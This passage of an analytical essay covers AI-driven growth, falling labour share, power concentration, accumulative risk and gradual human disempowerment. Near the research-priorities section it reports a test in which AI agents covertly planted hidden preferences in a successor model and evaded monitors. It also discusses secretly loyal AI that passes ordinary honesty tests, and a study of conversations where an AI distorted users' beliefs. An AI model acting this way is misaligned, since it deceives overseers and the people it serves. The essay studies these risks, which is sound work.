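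These are good figures for a rich country, but they are similar to those of an ordinary boom and far from explosive growth. Even if the US sustained 4.3% growth, which is unlikely, its output would double only every 16 years.

### Why AI can leap while output barely moves

METR's main estimate is that Anthropic's models have improved almost twice as fast since October 2025 as they did before. Over roughly the same period, American output per hour grew by only about 2%. Several things can explain the gap, and they have different implications for what comes next.

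Part of the growth came from building AI rather than using it. A new data centre counts as output once it is built, even if nobody ever uses it. *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026) reported that, in the first estimate for the third quarter, business investment grew at an annual rate of 12.7% and investment in computers and related equipment at 37.4%. Imported chips lowered measured growth, and home building shrank as data centres crowded it out. The growth rate of 4.3% therefore partly reflects what companies expect from AI, and would fall if they expected less.

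New technology also takes time to spread. Americans used generative AI in only 5.7% of their working hours in mid-2025, up from 4.1% in late 2024, according to The Nightly's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*. If it made those hours 30% more productive, output per hour would rise by a total of 1.7%, spread over the years the change took. People surely use AI much more by now, but a company can buy access to a model in an afternoon and still need years to reorganise its work around it. Productivity may even fall at first, while staff spend time on changes that raise output later, a pattern economists call a J-curve.

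Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs the Stanford lab, thinks productivity growth has picked up. *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, 2026) reported in February that he saw productivity growth doubling in 2025 as companies entered a "harvest phase". In July, his lab's tracker showed no break in productivity growth. Both can be true, because growth can double from a low rate and still be within its normal range.

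*America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, is more sceptical. In the late 1990s, productivity rose because output growth rose to about 5% a year. After the financial crisis of 2008 and 2009, it rose because companies cut working hours faster than output fell or slowed, and CSIS finds that recent growth looks more like this second pattern. The third quarter of 2026 was closer to the 1990s, but one such quarter, after two weak ones within a year, isn't enough to show which pattern recent growth follows.

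Bottlenecks could keep growth figures low even after AI has spread everywhere. A company whose engineers write code eight times as fast still has to wait for customers, permits and deliveries. If the problem is lags, growth will come later, but if it is bottlenecks, growth may not come until AI or robots can also do the slow tasks.

Output statistics miss some gains. When AI gives people free advice that they once paid for, measured output can fall even though they are better off. The national accounts mostly value a company's own research at what it costs, so a proof that cost $10,000 adds about $10,000, however important it is. If AI makes research a hundred times cheaper, the measured contribution of research could shrink. Still, these omissions cannot hide a growth singularity. For real growth of 30% to be reported as 4%, statisticians would have to miss 26 percentage points every year.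 The missing goods would also still need energy, and energy use was growing at about its usual rate in July.

### Either singularity without the other

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) argues that the intelligence explosion is a separate thesis from an economic speed-up. Yudkowsky's example is an earlier model by Hanson, in which companies scan human brains and run copies of them on computers. Once companies can make skilled workers as easily as they make computers, output doubles within months, yet no mind in the model is more intelligent than a person. Hanson stresses that his forecast doesn't depend on how fast machine intelligence improves. Robots that could do every job and build more robots might have the same effect even if their software never improved.

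An intelligence explosion could also leave economic output almost unchanged for some time. It requires machines to automate AI research, which is a tiny part of the economy and happens mostly on computers, whereas a growth singularity requires them to automate nearly everything people pay for. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) adds that models must become both more capable and more efficient to sustain the research loop. Greater efficiency lets the same chips run more AI researchers, which the loop needs just as Kremer's needed a growing population. A company could meet both conditions inside its own data centres while builders, hospitals and farms worked much as before.

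Growth figures also arrive late and are subject to revision. The US government publishes its first estimate of output about a month after each quarter ends, and in the third quarter of 2026 it then revised growth by 0.9 percentage points. If an intelligence explosion took six months, it could be over before it appeared in the growth figures.

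## Alignment priorities under explosive growth

People who expect a growth singularity would watch output, the share of income that goes to workers, and the range of tasks machines can do alone. They would probably have a few years to react, but a country can spend longer on a single tax reform than output takes to double at 30% growth. Power would go to the owners of the chips, data centres, robots and power stations that produce the output. The human check on that power most likely to fail first is the ability to refuse work, because a strike doesn't hurt an employer who can replace the strikers with machines.

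### Aligned to whom

An AI system can cause these problems even when it is aligned with its owners. Suppose a company's AI is honest, safe and completely obedient, and the owners ask it to cut costs. It replaces most of the staff, lawfully and competently. If every company does the same, most people may end up with little income and no bargaining power.

Two households might each earn $60,000 a year in wages, while the first also receives $5,000 from its savings and the second receives $500,000. The second household's income is then about nine times the first's. If wages disappear and income from capital rises tenfold, the first household gets $50,000 and the second gets $5 million, or 100 times as much. The first household's income has fallen by $15,000, even though the economy is much richer.

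Making AI more obedient would not help that household and might even speed up the change, since owners will replace staff sooner with systems they trust. Under this definition, the most important alignment question is therefore whose aims a system serves.

The worry about power depends on several steps, any of which could fail: machines reduce the demand for human work, income moves from workers to the owners of capital, a small group owns most of that capital, and the group turns its wealth into political power.

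### Whether machines lower the demand for people

Growiec and Prettner argue that once machines can do every task that people pay for, people will find work only as long as they cost less than the machines. If a machine can do an hour of bookkeeping for $5, competition should push a bookkeeper's pay towards $5 an hour. If the machine's cost then halves every two years, the bookkeeper could charge only about 63 cents an hour after six years.

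The main reply is that tasks only people can do would become more valuable. In the earlier bottleneck calculation, making 90% of tasks a hundred times as productive raised the remaining tasks' share of the value of output from 10% to 92%. If only people can do those remaining tasks, and the number of people doing them stays the same, their pay rises 84-fold. If everybody else moves into the same jobs, pay per job rises much less, but workers still receive about half of an economy that is 53 times as large.

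This answer works as long as machines don't do the last tenth of tasks. Once a robot can do one of those tasks and customers don't mind, the robot's price limits what a person can charge. So whether the answer holds depends on how many tasks people will insist on having a person do. In an interview with Bhatt in *Bangkok*, Clark said he would send his children to a human school even if a robot school got better results. He expects similar preferences in health care.

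But a preference for human service doesn't guarantee good pay, because many people may be able to provide it. Kurtenbach (2026) reported in *IMF-World Bank meetings focus on global risks and potential benefits of AI* that Kristalina Georgieva, who heads the IMF, expects AI's net effect on jobs to be positive but warned that "services don't pay a lot". Her example was young people who would once have gone into routine professional jobs and now serve coffee.

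*What remains scarce after AGI* (2026), an interview with the economists Alex Imas and Philip Trammell, considers both full employment in "relational" work, where customers pay partly for human contact, and a collapse of labour's share of income. Nobody has the data to say which outcome is more likely, because economists have not measured how people's spending changes as machine-made goods get cheaper.

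### Pay and jobs in 2026

American workers receive a smaller share of income than at any time since records began in 1929. Employee pay and benefits were 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). That year is on course to be the first in which the share is below half. In an economy of about $33 trillion, each percentage point is worth $330 billion a year. Pay can still rise while its share falls, if profits rise faster.

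AI is hard to blame for most of this decline, which began long before companies could use AI to do office work. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' own measure of labour's share stayed between about 60% and 65% from the Second World War until early this century. *A new low for American workers* (Crosby, 2026) reports that it fell from 63.9% at the start of 2000 to 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026. AI may be speeding up the decline, since the share fell by 0.9 percentage points between the first and second quarters of 2026, but one quarter is weak evidence.

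The evidence on jobs has similar limits. *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*, a November report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, finds that the United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than if the 2005 to 2019 trend had continued. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. Most of the missing workers were never hired, so layoff counts do not include them.

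The report names AI as a possible cause, but Irwin and Brown (2026) point out in *1m+ missing jobs* that higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom may also explain part of the gap. The fall also began when AI was far less capable than it is now. A better clue is that the entry-level share of job postings was 3% to 8% lower than usual in industries that use AI widely, but about normal in the economy as a whole. Even this could partly reflect other problems in those industries.

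*The World Can't Afford to Get AI Wrong* (Georgieva, 2026) finds no apparent effect on the job market so far, although IMF research on Asia and the Pacific found that demand for workers had fallen by about 10% in the occupations most exposed to AI. *Workforce in motion*, a McKinsey report (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026), estimates that the US could create more jobs over the next decade than automation replaces. About 11 million workers might have to change occupation, and only one in seven of them could do so with little or no retraining.

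Spread over ten years, that is 1.1 million moves a year. Over two years, it would be 5.5 million a year, and many people would lose their job before they had trained for a new one. None of these figures comes from an economy growing at anything close to 30%, so we can't be sure from them what would happen in one. They suggest the effects would show up in hiring earlier than in layoffs.

### From income to ownership to power

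Even if nearly all income goes to capital, millions of people could own that capital through pension funds and shares. Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, thinks much depends on competition between AI companies. In his hopeful case, reported in Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026), AI becomes "a cheap and ubiquitous commodity" and small businesses gain skills they could never afford before. In the other, the gains go to the owners of a handful of winning companies.

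Growiec and Prettner give a reason to expect concentration. Anyone with enough hardware can copy software at almost no cost, so the best AI system can run on every available chip, whereas the cleverest person has only one brain. Clark, in *Import AI 482*, describes Noeri, a start-up that is trying to make the industry less concentrated. It wants the most advanced AI to come from many small models, each tuned to a particular place, people or problem, but it has $110 million, far less than the largest companies spend.

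The step from wealth to political power is the least certain. Rich people can pay for campaigns and lobbying, but each still has only one vote. According to Reuters, a backlash against the rapid AI build-out helped swing the American midterm elections in November 2026, so voters can still turn against a very rich industry. Voters would have less power if governments no longer needed workers to pay taxes, run offices and serve in armies.

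*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that a small group could seize power. That could happen without these steps and while most people still had jobs, so watching labour's share of income would not give a reliable warning.

### What a year's delay costs

A safety measure that delays growth sacrifices more output when growth is faster. This is true, for example, of a measure that holds output at its present level for one year, after which output grows at the same rate as it would have without the delay.

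| Growth per year | Output compared with no delay | Output lost over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 2.9% lower | About four months of today's output |
| 30% | 23% lower | About 12.8 years of today's output |

If the economy still grew by 3% during the year of delay, the second loss would be about 11.5 years of today's output. Either way, a finance minister would hardly notice the delay at 3% growth but would face heavy pressure to cancel it at 30%. The harm from the delay would also be easy to see, for example in patients waiting for a new medicine, while nobody could identify the people a safety measure had saved.

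Companies would feel the same pressure. Suppose productivity grows at the same rate as output, and one company spends three months checking each new system while its rivals don't. It falls 0.7% behind them at 3% growth and 6.8% behind at 30%. If profit margins in its industry are 5%, then at 30% growth its rivals can charge less than its costs and still make money. Growiec and Prettner expect such competition to make companies give up human control of decisions, even when they would like to keep it, because humans decide much more slowly.

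Lost output overstates how much a delay would hurt people, however. After ten years of 30% growth, they would be 13.8 times as rich as today without a delay and 10.6 times as rich with a one-year delay. Most would probably accept that difference to avoid even a small chance of dying. Growiec and Prettner reach a similar result with a model in which a benevolent planner weighs faster growth against the risk of human extinction. Under realistic assumptions about how much risk people accept, the planner spends a great deal to reduce the danger and may refuse to develop the technology if some risk remains. The result can reverse if the benefit people get from extra consumption has no upper limit, but even then the planner spends a remarkable amount on safety.

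No planner chooses safety measures on everyone's behalf. A company that moves fast keeps much of the profit but bears only a small part of the risk, so safety measures that would be worthwhile for society as a whole can still be a bad deal for each company.

### Clark's lecture to the IMF

In a lecture on 17 October 2026, Clark quoted Vinge's definition of the singularity, which wasn't about economics, but drew mostly economic conclusions from it. Clark said Anthropic's economic simulations suggest that US output could reach $44 trillion by 2030 if AI can do a broad range of tasks by itself and spreads quickly.

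That would be unprecedented for the modern American economy, but it is far from explosive. Going from $33 trillion to $44 trillion in four years takes growth of about 7.5% a year, a quarter of the usual threshold for explosive growth. Clark did not say whether the figure includes inflation, and if it does, real growth would be lower still. The 7.5% rate is still well above his earlier forecast of 3% to 5%, which Conversations with Tyler's *Jack Clark on AI's Uneven Impact* contrasts with the 20% to 30% some enthusiasts expect. Two days before the lecture, Georgieva wrote that AI could add around half a percentage point a year to world growth over the next decade.

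On growth, he argued that ideas have become harder to find and that AI can supply more researchers. The world has about 10 million scientists, and he asked what would happen if they directed a billion virtual ones. He expected laboratories, robots and clinical trials to become the bottleneck, so he urged governments to build capacity now and get discoveries into use faster. He also regretted that few had listened to his advice to build data centres and power supplies.

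Clark's lecture was mostly about sharing the benefits. Someone who took Vinge's definition literally would probably have spent it on how to control minds beyond human understanding. Clark discussed this briefly, asking how much AI research people should leave to AI, warning that they could lose control of it, and calling for rules and restraint. His audience of economists and bankers may explain the emphasis, and he promised to write more about the risks later. The day before, on a panel with Georgieva, he had compared AI development to "Formula 1 at night without maybe brakes in the cars".

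Anthropic would benefit if governments followed much of his advice, since it needs data centres, power and laboratories. That doesn't make the advice wrong, but if a country builds all of this, the profits may still go to the company whose models run on it.

### Taxes, ownership and other levers

Economic growth does not automatically compensate the people it harms. Tiff Macklem, the governor of the Bank of Canada, compared AI's effect on jobs to freer trade, which raised millions out of poverty while many millions of others lost their livelihoods.

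Taxes can move income from the winners to everybody else. Suppose wages and capital income each make up half of output, and a government taxes them at 30% and 15%. Its revenue is 22.5% of output. If labour's share halves while output doubles, revenue falls to 18.75% of output, but the government still collects two-thirds more than before. Raising money would be easier than getting powerful owners to accept higher taxes.

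A tax on capital also slows growth. In the earlier example of an economy run by machines, people reinvested 40% of output and the stock of machines grew by 30% a year. If the government took a quarter of output and people spent that money on living expenses, growth would fall to 20%. Many voters might think that worthwhile. A tax on compute is simpler to collect, because officials can count chips, but companies could move their data centres abroad. The tax would also have to rise as software improved. If the same chips do three times as much work, a fixed tax per chip falls to a third of its former level per unit of work.

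Public ownership gives people an income that doesn't depend on yearly tax votes. If a public fund owned 10% of all capital, and capital received 90% of income, the fund would receive 9% of output. After a tenfold rise in output, that would equal 90% of today's national income. But whoever runs the fund could gain a great deal of power. Citizens who live on its dividends would also lose money whenever safety work caused a delay, so broad ownership could weaken public support for caution.

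Neither taxes nor dividends would restore the power to refuse work. Gene Sperling, who advised three US presidents on economic policy, would therefore put full employment ahead of cash payments, using revenue from AI to create jobs in care, education and public services. Irwin and Brown quote his argument that tight job markets let workers demand better wages and conditions. This works only if people need a person to provide those services, because a worker whose job exists mainly to provide an income gains little leverage by threatening to leave.

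Countries without large AI companies have little to tax or own. Bhatt asked Clark what he would do as finance minister of a poor country. Clark said he would pay for labour market data and graduate work placements rather than expensive power plants or data centres. He would invest the rest in existing companies or in other ways to profit from the supply chains for AI, science and robotics, and discourage sales of such companies to foreign buyers. This could work for a country with important minerals or specialised factories, but others would depend on the leading countries to share. A promise to share profits above some level is easy to make before anybody knows who will earn those profits, but hard to enforce afterwards, so poorer countries would be safer with shares they already hold.

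Competition law could keep AI cheap and stop a few companies from taking most of the gains. Georgieva describes how the largest cloud companies invest in AI developers that then buy computing capacity from them, and authorities could examine such deals. But more competition also puts more pressure on companies to skip safety checks. Competition authorities may object if companies agree to slow down, so governments that want both low prices and caution would probably have to write the safety rules themselves and apply them to every company.

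Restricting chips and energy is the most forceful way to control growth, because an economy run by machines needs both to grow. A government could limit new grid connections, for example, without understanding any AI model. But whoever controls these supplies can also decide which companies and countries grow. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore want the hardware spread out and access to the most advanced AI kept open to many parties, within and between countries.

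### Research that becomes more urgent

The first priority is to measure automation better, because most of these levers depend on knowing when and where machines are replacing people. Brookings' *Traditional labor market data isn’t keeping up with jobs* finds that standard statistics can miss work created by new technologies. The main American database of job tasks is also rarely updated, according to the interview with Imas and Trammell. A useful survey would ask companies which tasks they have stopped hiring people for, since the missing workers in the Burning Glass report were never on a payroll.

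Growth forecasting also matters more, because governments have to choose a tax system years ahead, and the one suited to Clark's scenario is very different from the one suited to Georgieva's estimate. Forecasts would be more useful if forecasters named the tasks they expected to remain slow, so that people could check those tasks directly instead of waiting for output figures.

A more urgent problem for alignment researchers is detecting AI that is secretly loyal to a narrow group. Such a system could serve millions of customers well and help its makers only at one decisive moment, such as a disputed election. Ordinary tests of honesty and obedience might never trigger the hidden behaviour, and the people who run the tests may be the ones who put it there.

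A test by Scale AI suggests that hiding such changes is feasible. In Clark's account, researchers gave AI agents an ordinary task in building a successor model and a secret one, such as planting a hidden preference. The agents installed the secret change in 135 of 374 attempts (36%). When researchers told them to stay covert, without explaining how, some successful attempts looked no more suspicious to the monitors than honest work. The result is especially relevant here because the agents were following instructions, and an employee with access could give the same ones. Outside inspectors would need to see the training data and the model itself, as well as its answers.

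Reliability also matters more when the same few models do much of the world's work. If AI makes one serious mistake in every million tasks and does 10 billion tasks a day, it makes 10,000 serious mistakes a day. If the number of tasks grows by 30% a year, the error rate has to fall by about 93% over ten years to keep the daily total at 10,000. Mistakes that happen together are worse than the same number spread out, because people can repair one failed payment system much more easily than all of them at once. Researchers need to test whether different models fail on the same inputs, and companies that run essential services need a backup that doesn't depend on the same model.

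## Diffuse transformation: losing influence without a takeover

In a diffuse transformation, companies, ministries, newspapers and families each hand some decisions to AI, usually for good reasons, and people end up with little say over the combined result. They could lose control of their future this way without explosive growth, an escaped AI or an AI owner who wants to rule.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) helps explain why there may be nobody to raise the alarm. A company has a board that sets goals and checks whether managers meet them, but humanity has no such body and no agreed aims. It steers itself through markets, politics and culture, which let billions of people change their collective goals when they dislike where they are heading. People could lose this ability through a long series of local decisions to delegate, many of them rational.

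### Decisive and accumulative risk

Most accounts of how AI could destroy or permanently cripple civilisation describe a sudden event. Toby Ord, for example, has written that a true existential catastrophe must be "the decisive moment of human history". In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh calls this kind of risk decisive and contrasts it with accumulative risk, in which many smaller harms add up to a catastrophe.

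In the decisive case, a single superintelligent system reaches every part of society, and each resource it acquires makes it harder to stop. In the accumulative case, many ordinary AI systems each disrupt one part of society. The disruptions spread and combine, and society gets worse at recovering from them. Eventually, an event that society could once have survived causes a permanent collapse. Kasirzadeh compares this with climate change, where no single emission matters much.

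Her main example is a scenario set in 2040, which she calls the "perfect storm MISTER", an acronym for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and lost trust, economic damage, and eroded rights. AI assistants tailor propaganda to each person and adjust it as people respond, while convincing fakes make it hard for people to agree on basic facts. Criminals break into household devices and link them into networks that attack power grids, and private laboratories with little expertise use AI to develop deadlier germs. Governments watch people so closely that many censor themselves. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth. A basic income has fallen short, partly because companies resist the taxes needed to fund it.

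These problems make one another worse. When governments increase surveillance, citizens resist, and governments respond with more surveillance. Losing a job to AI could also make people more receptive to propaganda, and disagreement about facts will make it harder for a country to settle tax policy.

Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts power on three continents. Financial markets, already unstable, crash. Riots break out, and years of disinformation have left people too suspicious to cooperate. AI systems in hospitals and communication networks start to fail, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. In a healthier world, the same attack might have caused only a month of severe disruption.

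Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that today's world is much more connected, as COVID-19 showed when it disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. This explains how a collapse could become global, but not why it would be permanent. Most economies recovered from the pandemic within a few years, and the same connections that spread the virus also delivered vaccines. She allows for a weaker version of her hypothesis, in which the harms add up to a catastrophe that may not be existential, and the scenario supports that version better.

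### How resilience could run out unnoticed

A simple calculation shows why people might miss such a decline. Let resilience be the size of the largest shock that a society can survive, and suppose it starts at 100. Repairs and reforms add 5 points a year. Damage from AI starts at 4 points a year and grows by 10% a year. After *t* years, resilience is

R(t) = 100 + 5t − 4 · (1.1^t − 1) / ln 1.1

Resilience rises slightly at first, so society would appear to be coping in early measurements. Damage overtakes recovery after about 2.3 years, and resilience is gone after about 18.

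| Year | Damage per year | Resilience | Cut in damage needed to stop the decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 100 | None |
| 5 | 6.4 | 99 | 22% |
| 10 | 10.4 | 83 | 52% |
| 15 | 16.7 | 42 | 70% |
| 18 | 22.2 | 0 | Too late |

No single event causes the loss. Just over half of it comes in the last four years, even though damage grows at the same rate throughout. A shock of 30 points would be survivable in year 10 but fatal in year 16, and people would probably blame the shock. The table also shows that a reform that would have stopped the decline in year 5 makes little difference in year 15.

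The numbers are invented, and nobody has measured a society's resilience using a scale like this. The outcome also depends on the assumption that damage keeps growing while people's efforts to repair it stay the same, which critics of these scenarios dispute.

### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how people could lose influence without a cyberattack or a collapse. Its argument starts from two reasons that institutions serve people. People steer institutions deliberately, for example by voting and by choosing what to buy, and institutions depend on people to do their work. This dependence is easy to overlook because it has always existed, but it means that an employer who pays too little loses staff, and even a dictator has to worry that soldiers will refuse to fire on a crowd.

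AI could remove people's influence without anyone intending it to. If AI does a job better and more cheaply than people, a company that keeps its human staff loses business to one that replaces them. Governments competing with other countries and publishers competing for readers face the same pressure. As institutions need people less, they have less reason to treat people well, and people have fewer ways to make them do so.

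| System | Why it needs people now | What could change | What people lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | They produce goods and buy them | AI does the work, and companies sell more to one another | The power to strike or boycott, and money to pay for campaigns and lawyers |
| Culture | They create ideas and pass them on | AI produces much of what people read and watch, and keeps many of them company | A shared understanding of what is going wrong |
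| State | They pay taxes, run offices and serve in armies | Taxes on AI companies pay for a state that AI largely runs and defends | Influence over officials, and the power to refuse orders |

People normally use one of these systems to correct another. If companies treat workers badly, voters can demand new laws, and if a government lies, journalists can expose it. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this fails when all three systems drift at the same time. Suppose voters want to protect human jobs. Companies that profit from replacing people can spend some of the profit lobbying lawmakers and influencing public opinion. If they succeed, they earn more and can lobby harder the next time. Meanwhile, the voters have less money to organise with and may get most of their information from the companies' own AI systems.

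People might keep all their formal rights throughout. Elections would still take place, but officials would depend on AI advice they couldn't evaluate, and the government's income wouldn't depend on whether citizens prospered. In the worst case, people could no longer secure even food and shelter. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a more comfortable version, in which people remain numerous and well off but have permanently lost any meaningful influence over civilisation's direction.

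*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) groups Kasirzadeh's "perfect storm" scenario and gradual disempowerment together as "gradual loss of control". Both are slow and involve many AI systems, but in the perfect storm institutions work worse and worse until they fail, while under gradual disempowerment they may work better every year by their own measures, such as profit and speed. Preparing for blackouts and crashes would therefore do little to prevent gradual disempowerment.

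The weakest step is probably the claim that institutions serve people largely because they need people. Kulveit and colleagues support it with rentier states, which live on income from natural resources such as oil and can therefore ignore their citizens. But Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it has remained one. Good institutions may therefore outlast some of the dependence that helped create them. Norway is only a partial test, though, because it still needs workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and every country so far has needed at least one of the three.

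### Jedlička's objection that people would fight back

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences objects that both scenarios portray people as far too passive and contain only reinforcing feedback, in which each harm leads to more harm. He argues that real societies also produce feedback that slows or reverses a trend, because people notice what is happening to them, argue about what it means and organise.

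Jedlička's historical examples of resistance include the Luddites, English textile workers who destroyed machines in 1811 and 1812, and the Swing Riots of the 1830s, in which farm workers broke threshing machines. In 2023, American screenwriters went on strike and demanded rules on the use of AI. Jedlička expects stronger resistance in future, partly because many of the workers AI threatens are highly skilled and may be better at organising. He imagines a conflict between "AI-loyalists", whose income depends on the industry, and "anti-AI radicals", who have lost their work or independence to it.

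In this account, people's beliefs about AI matter as much as what AI does. If customers think a bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it fails, even if it was sound. Similarly, workers who blame AI for layoffs may turn against it even if their employer's bad decisions were the cause. Some people may grow attached to AI companions and defend them, while others may feel that AI limits their freedom and rebel.

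Countries would also respond differently. Jedlička thinks the European Union's job protections and welfare systems may help it absorb the shock, while China's government has tighter control over how companies deploy AI. Kulveit and colleagues warn of global and permanent disempowerment, which requires every major region to reach the same outcome despite these differences.

### The social singularity

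Jedlička suggests that society could change abruptly before the technology does. He calls this a "social singularity", a social discontinuity that people cause because they expect a technological singularity or believe that it has begun. A response such as a protest or a delayed law counts only if it is strong enough to redirect how people develop, deploy or govern AI.

On this definition, predicting the singularity can prevent it. If enough people believe that superintelligence is near and fear it, they may stop it from arriving. The prediction can also speed up its arrival, for example by persuading governments to invest heavily in AI before a rival does. Ulam's 1958 account of von Neumann's remark treated the technical change and the change in human life as a single event, but on Jedlička's view either could happen without the other.

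Some events of 2026 fit the early part of this description. Hassabis chose provocative words to prompt action, OpenAI called for limits on superintelligence that doesn't exist yet, and a backlash against the AI build-out helped swing the American midterm elections. None of this clearly meets Jedlička's threshold. Forecasters expected even Anthropic's six-week training delay to postpone dangerous capabilities by only a few days.

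The idea is hard to test because Jedlička doesn't say how much redirection is enough. He also admits that such upheavals are notoriously difficult to predict and that his account is not a complete predictive model. The account is more useful as a warning to forecasters that their forecasts can change the behaviour they are trying to predict.

### Whether resistance would be enough

Jedlička slightly overstates his case against Kasirzadeh. She draws accumulative risk as a zigzag line to allow for local recoveries, and notes that researchers don't yet know how to tell when corrective feedback is about to be overwhelmed. But his criticism of her scenario is fair, because no attempt at correction succeeds in it.

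Kulveit and colleagues expect resistance to weaken over time. Governments could use AI for policing and defence, so a protest movement could no longer count on soldiers or police officers changing sides. Companies and countries that refused to replace people with AI would fall behind those that replaced them. Resistance can also add to the damage, as in Kasirzadeh's cycle of protest and surveillance.

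The historical record supports Jedlička less than it first appears to. The Luddites did not stop the power loom, and he concedes that the direct impact of such revolts was often short-lived. Workers later won better pay, shorter hours and the vote, but they did so when factories couldn't run without them and armies needed millions of recruits. These victories are evidence that resistance works while institutions depend on people, and Kulveit and colleagues expect that dependence to disappear.

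Still, the condition won't disappear suddenly, and people may act while it holds. In the resilience example, if recovery also grew by 10% a year, it would always exceed damage and resilience would never fall. If recovery grew by 5% a year, resilience would last about 22 years instead of 18. Resistance therefore refutes the scenarios only if it grows about as fast as the problem or starts early enough to stop the problem from growing.

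Jedlička himself thinks events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest suddenly interrupts them, and that a failed revolt could strengthen the existing order for decades. He also warns of survivorship bias, since the societies still here to study are the ones that escaped their technological traps. Given these concessions, his paper supports considering more possible futures much more strongly than it supports the claim that people will keep their influence.

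### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, agree that AI will change society through many separate uses, but they are much less alarmed. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed the world over decades while people stayed in charge.

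They distinguish between inventing AI methods, developing products and adopting those products. Only adoption changes most people's lives, and it can happen no faster than organisations can change. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years, until their owners redesigned whole buildings and jobs around it. Safety concerns slow adoption further. One tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, seemed accurate in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals, partly because it had learned from whether doctors had already prescribed antibiotics.

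Narayanan and Kapoor expect more and more human jobs to consist of controlling AI, by specifying what it should do, monitoring it and auditing the results. They think market forces will mostly bring this about, because poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be profitable. Kulveit and colleagues expect market forces to push people out instead.

Both could be right at different times. Suppose it costs a company $5 to have a person check an AI decision, a wrong decision costs it $1,000, and the reviewer catches 90% of mistakes. If the AI is wrong 1% of the time, each check saves $9 on average, and the company keeps the reviewer. If the AI is wrong 0.1% of the time, each check saves only 90 cents, and the company has a financial reason to drop the reviewer. The check breaks even at an error rate of about 0.56%. The reviewer may also have prevented harm to people outside the company,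 but the company's calculation doesn't include that harm unless a law makes the company pay for it.

Narayanan and Kapoor partly acknowledge this problem. They write that when a person must approve every decision, the approval tends to become a formality or the system tends to lose out to a less safe competitor. They prefer safeguards that need less human time, such as automatic shut-offs, and want regulation to support human control. These measures would help prevent accidents, but they would do less about a system that works as its owner intends and gradually leaves everyone else without influence.

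In the essay, Narayanan and Kapoor relate their concerns to Kasirzadeh's accumulative risk. They warn of inequality, concentrated power, mass surveillance and democratic backsliding, but consider these unlikely to threaten humanity's existence. Their concerns also depend less on malicious actors. Kasirzadeh's scenario relies on cyberattackers, whereas they worry about "the current path of capitalism". They leave out military AI, a large omission here because a state's need for soldiers helps protect its citizens.

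Productivity figures for 2026 fit the essay's prediction of slow economic change. But Narayanan and Kapoor expected to find relatively few real-world intellectual tasks in which AI far outperforms people, as it does in chess, and AI's mathematical proofs in 2026 count against that. They also predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. If they are wrong about persuasion, the cultural part of the disempowerment argument becomes much stronger.

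Slow change doesn't by itself make AI similar to earlier technologies. *AI is not normal technology* objects that the essay doesn't justify the step from "impacts arrive gradually" to "this is continuous with past technologies." *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* points out that people could move to mental work when machines replaced muscle power, and asks what they would move to next. It also reads the essay as expecting something close to AGI within a few decades, which would make "normal" an odd word for it. These objections don't refute the essay's predictions about speed, but the disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues predict is also slow.

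### What people have handed over so far

The largest study of how AI affects people's control over their own lives, *Who's in Charge?* (2026), is about individuals. Sharma, McCain and colleagues used an automated, privacy-preserving method to analyse 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's moral judgement, or lead the user to outsource decisions that ought to reflect personal values. Giving up a skill didn't count by itself, since someone who relies on satellite navigation and can no longer steer by the stars can still go where they want.

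Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which Claude might seriously distort a user's view of reality, occurred in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At 100 million conversations a day, that would still be 76,000 cases. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle showed at least moderate potential for harm, compared with less than 1% of those on software development. Some users asked Claude what to write to a romantic partner, apparently sent the text word for word, and came back for the next message. A few later expressed regret, saying things such as "it wasn't me".

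Sharma and colleagues found that, among conversations users chose to rate, the share with at least moderate potential for disempowerment rose between late 2024 and late 2025. They could not tell why, and the change may partly reflect which users gave feedback. Users also rated these conversations more positively than average. This resembles, on a small scale, the process that Kulveit and colleagues fear. If companies train AI on what users like, and users like handing over their judgement, the next model may encourage them to hand over more.

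The study provides little evidence about institutions, however, because a person who lets Claude write love letters can still vote, strike and sue. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, and the other two had helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*, so the team had reasons both to play down the problem and to look for it. Claude models did the classifying, though they agreed closely with human reviewers on a test set.

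Evidence on institutions is much thinner. American workers' share of income has fallen to a record low, but most of that decline came before AI could do office work. Members of Britain's House of Commons appear to use AI to help write speeches, but they could be using it for anything from correcting grammar to supplying opinions. AI companies have probably gone furthest in delegating work to AI. OpenAI's agents already run for more hours than its researchers work, though people still direct them. This shows how quickly a willing organisation can delegate work, but AI companies are unusual, and people can delegate work without losing the power to decide what it is for.

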